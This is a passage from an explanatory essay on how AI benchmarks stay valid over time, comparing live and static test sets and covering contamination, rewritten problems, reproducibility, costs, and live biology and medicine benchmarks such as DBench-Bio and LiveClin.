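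Without a link between versions of a benchmark, readers can mistake a change in scale for a change in ability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examined Artificial Analysis's composite index, which combines many benchmarks and replaces them over time. The index has had three named versions since 2024, and its scale has changed at least five more times under the same name. After a change, the median model kept between 56% and 88% of its old score, so a model with 70 points could drop to between 39 and 62 without getting any worse. MathArena's team links its editions through its expected performance figure, and found that models' scores before and after their release were almost always consistent.

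### Replacing some questions, or rewriting them

Some benchmarks try to keep the advantages of both approaches. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that designers of exams for people have long linked them by repeating a few questions, called anchor items. They treat each repeated question as equally difficult in both exams, which puts the scores on one scale.

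*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 1,000 questions on mathematics, programming, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, and keeps the rest. Monthly updates would replace the whole benchmark in about six months. The team keeps the newest sixth private for a month. To limit costs, it keeps at most 50 models on the leaderboard and expects to run them on about 200 questions a month.

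The models' ranking hardly changed over the first two updates, with rank correlations above 0.997 between consecutive versions. A high correlation was easy to get because consecutive versions shared most of their questions and the 40 models ranged from very weak to the best available. The first update added 90 questions to the existing 910, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000. Average scores fell by about 1.2% over the two updates, as we'd expect when the team removes the easiest tasks first.

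The private sixth could help detect leaks if the team compared a model's results on it with those on the public questions. For a model that scores 60%, the gap between about 167 private and 833 public questions has a standard error of about 4 points. By the formula for memorised answers, the model would need to have memorised about a fifth of the public questions for the gap to be clearly larger than sampling error. The repeated questions have also been public longest. If newer models have seen them, the fresh questions will look harder than they are, and using the repeated ones as anchors will make the newer models look better.

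Another approach is to write a new test that closely resembles an old one. In 2024, the company Scale AI published results on GSM1k, about 1,000 new handwritten problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of school word problems from 2021. According to White and colleagues, the results showed evidence that several models had overfitted to GSM8K, meaning that their scores there overstated how well they would do on similar new problems. Such a comparison measures overfitting cleanly only if the two tests are equally hard, and the new test stops being useful for models that later train on it.

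Altering existing problems takes less work than producing new ones. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) turned 86 of the 100 problems in three contests into templates. For example, one problem asks for the area defined by ||*x*| − 1| + ||*y*| − 1| ≤ 1. The template replaces each 1 with a variable *a*, and the answer becomes a formula in *a*, so a program can generate new versions. Each template gets up to five versions. The loose score gives a model credit for the share of versions it solves, and the strict score gives credit only if it solves all of them.

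The paper's main result is a large drop under the strict score. The table shows the average relative drop for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and for five small models further trained with reinforcement learning.

| Contest | Drop, strict score | Drop, loose score |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 47.9% | 15.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 58.8% | 16.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 72.9% | 14.3% |

The drop in the strict score is poor evidence of contamination, because requiring five correct answers instead of one lowers any imperfect model's score. Light-R1, one of the six models, scored 78.6% on the original AMC problems, 75.8% on the loose measure and 54.9% on the strict one. If it had had an independent 75.8% chance of solving each version of every problem, its strict score would have been only 25% (0.758⁵).

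Even the drops in loose scores are hard to attribute to leaks. The completion test found several memorised problems in AIME 2024 but none in AIME 2025, which is newer than Qwen2.5. Yet the small models' loose scores fell by about the same proportion on both exams. The four strongest models in the study, including DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, lost more on the newer exam (7% to 8%) than on the older one (3% to 6%). The altered problems may be a little harder, for example because the original numbers make the arithmetic easier. Altered copies therefore need a control, such as an exam too new to have leaked.

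### The case for keeping the questions fixed

A static benchmark allows a direct comparison between any two models, however far apart their release dates. A researcher can run a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same GPQA Diamond questions, without having to adjust the scores for differences between question sets. Researchers who use a benchmark as a reference domain for experiments can also compare their results with earlier ones on identical material.

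Fixed questions also justify more money and time because they stay in use longer. The money spent on GPQA also paid for expert and non-expert scores that remain useful years later. Paying a panel of mathematicians to attempt an ArXivMath edition would be a poor investment because the edition retires after three months. Longer use also leaves more time to find and correct errors. Epoch AI took a month to go from announcing FrontierMath's faults to releasing a corrected set, a third of the time an ArXivMath edition is in use. Humanity's Last Exam stayed in use long enough for auditors to check its chemistry and biology answers in 2025 and its physics questions in 2026. A mistake in a retired edition does less harm, but probably nobody will ever find it.

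Fixed sets also tend to give more precise scores because they are larger. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 7 points on an ArXivMath edition of 50 questions and 3.6 on GPQA Diamond. MathArena can reduce the standard error to about 4 points by pooling its three current editions, which total 157 questions.

The biggest advantage may be reproducibility. Epoch AI ran one open model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and settings and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance can explain on a test of this size. Which company hosted an open model mattered more. Some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or enforced lower length limits than they advertised. One never received the instruction that sets how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

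Such faults are easier to catch on GPQA, where evaluators can check their results against published ones, than on a new edition of a live benchmark. Hosts also tend to make more mistakes with recently released models, which are the ones evaluators most want to test on live benchmarks. Chen and colleagues list reliability and reproducibility as weaknesses of live and generated tests, and add that some of these tests do not control difficulty.

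Fixed questions have equally serious problems. Their exposure only increases over time. A test with rewritten questions may show that today's models did not memorise GPQA, but it can't show the same for models trained next year, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of closed models. Every developer also has time to compare versions of a model on the same questions, which raises scores even without a leak. The difficulty stays at the level that suited models when the questions were written, so Tier 4 of FrontierMath lasted only 14 months.

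Scores on a static benchmark aren't always comparable over time either. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, every model's score rose, so results from before and after June 2026 need to be linked before they can be compared, as with two editions of a live test. Epoch AI had already made earlier and later scores incomparable once, when it raised the token limit tenfold. Keeping the problems secret slows leaks, but it also hid FrontierMath's errors for over a year.

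Neither live nor static benchmarks are always cheaper. Writing an ArXivMath question costs about $2, but the team has to run every model again on each new edition. For a model as expensive as Gemini 4 Argon, twelve editions of 50 questions would cost about $6,900 a year, whereas a static test of 50 questions would cost $575 once. The cost of rerunning models is one reason so many live benchmarks stop, as LiveMathBench did after two editions.

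### Why live tests are rarer in laboratory science

A live benchmark also needs a constant supply of new questions with reliable answers. Mathematics is an unusually good source because contest organisers write new problems every year and researchers publish thousands of papers a month. The answers also follow from the questions by reasoning alone, so a solver needs no equipment, and a program can often check the answers.

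Even mathematics may run short of suitable questions. The AIME provides 30 a year, and the best models now solve nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues write that new contests are likely to reuse old problems. MathArena drops papers that mention the use of AI, so its supply of questions will shrink as more mathematicians use it. There are even fewer famous unsolved problems, and people or models solved 17 of the 68 in FrontierMath Erdős within three months.

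In laboratory science, the answer to a new question usually depends on an experiment. GPQA avoids this by asking about established theory, where a specialist can work out the answer. The papers published each month don't supply such questions, but they do report new results, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a live benchmark from those results in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge*.

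Yang and colleagues' benchmark, DBench-Bio, covers 12 areas of biology and medicine. Each month a program collects abstracts from leading journals, and a language model turns each one into a question and a reference answer made up of a few points. The model then rates each pair for relevance, clarity and whether it covers the paper's main finding, and the program keeps only the pairs with high ratings. The same model, given another prompt, scores the tested models' answers from 1 to 5. The first two editions had 4,231 and 3,791 questions, far more than any mathematics test described here. Yang and colleagues argue that people could never write questions fast enough to keep up with new model releases.

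All the models did poorly, including those that scored above 90% on the biology part of MMLU-Pro, a static exam. Yang and colleagues conclude that current models know established biology but struggle to derive new knowledge. Their own examples suggest a different explanation for some of the failures. One question is how the compound brusatol slows stomach cancer. The reference answer is that it binds to an enzyme called P4HA2 and sets off a chain of other effects. The tested model's answer included several plausible mechanisms, among them suppression of a protective pathway called NRF2, and the judge marked it wrong. Nobody could have deduced the role of P4HA2 without the experiment, and a compound can have more than one effect.

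Other questions aren't new. One asks for the main ways cancer cells evade the immune system, which textbooks cover. The model gave five, two of which clearly matched the reference list, and lost marks for leaving out the other reference answers. A recent abstract can summarise old knowledge, so its publication date doesn't guarantee a new question. Biologists also often post papers online months before a journal publishes them.

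Marking is the other difficulty, because a program can't compare two descriptions of a mechanism the way it compares two numbers. DeepSeek-V3.2 filtered the questions and marked the answers, but it was also one of the models under test. Three biologists checked 200 question-and-answer pairs, and a statistical test indicated that the model could replace a human judge. However, the biologists agreed with each other less about the marks for answers than about the quality of the questions.

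Medicine offers a more reliable source, since doctors regularly publish reports on individual patients whose diagnosis and treatment are known. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,605 multiple-choice questions based on 1,407 such reports, with renewal planned twice a year. A language model wrote the questions and 239 doctors checked them, which took 1,772 hours and cost $42,304, or about $6.40 per question. That is three times the cost of an ArXivMath question but a fraction of the cost of a GPQA question. The best model got 35.7% of the cases right, and senior doctors did better than every model.

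LiveClin also shows that score drops on newer questions are harder to interpret in a field where the right answers change. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its knowledge cutoff and nearly 10 points lower on later ones. Some of that gap may come from leaked case reports, but medical practice had also changed since the model's training. In mathematics, old theorems remain true, so a similar drop on newer problems of equal difficulty would be much stronger evidence of contamination.
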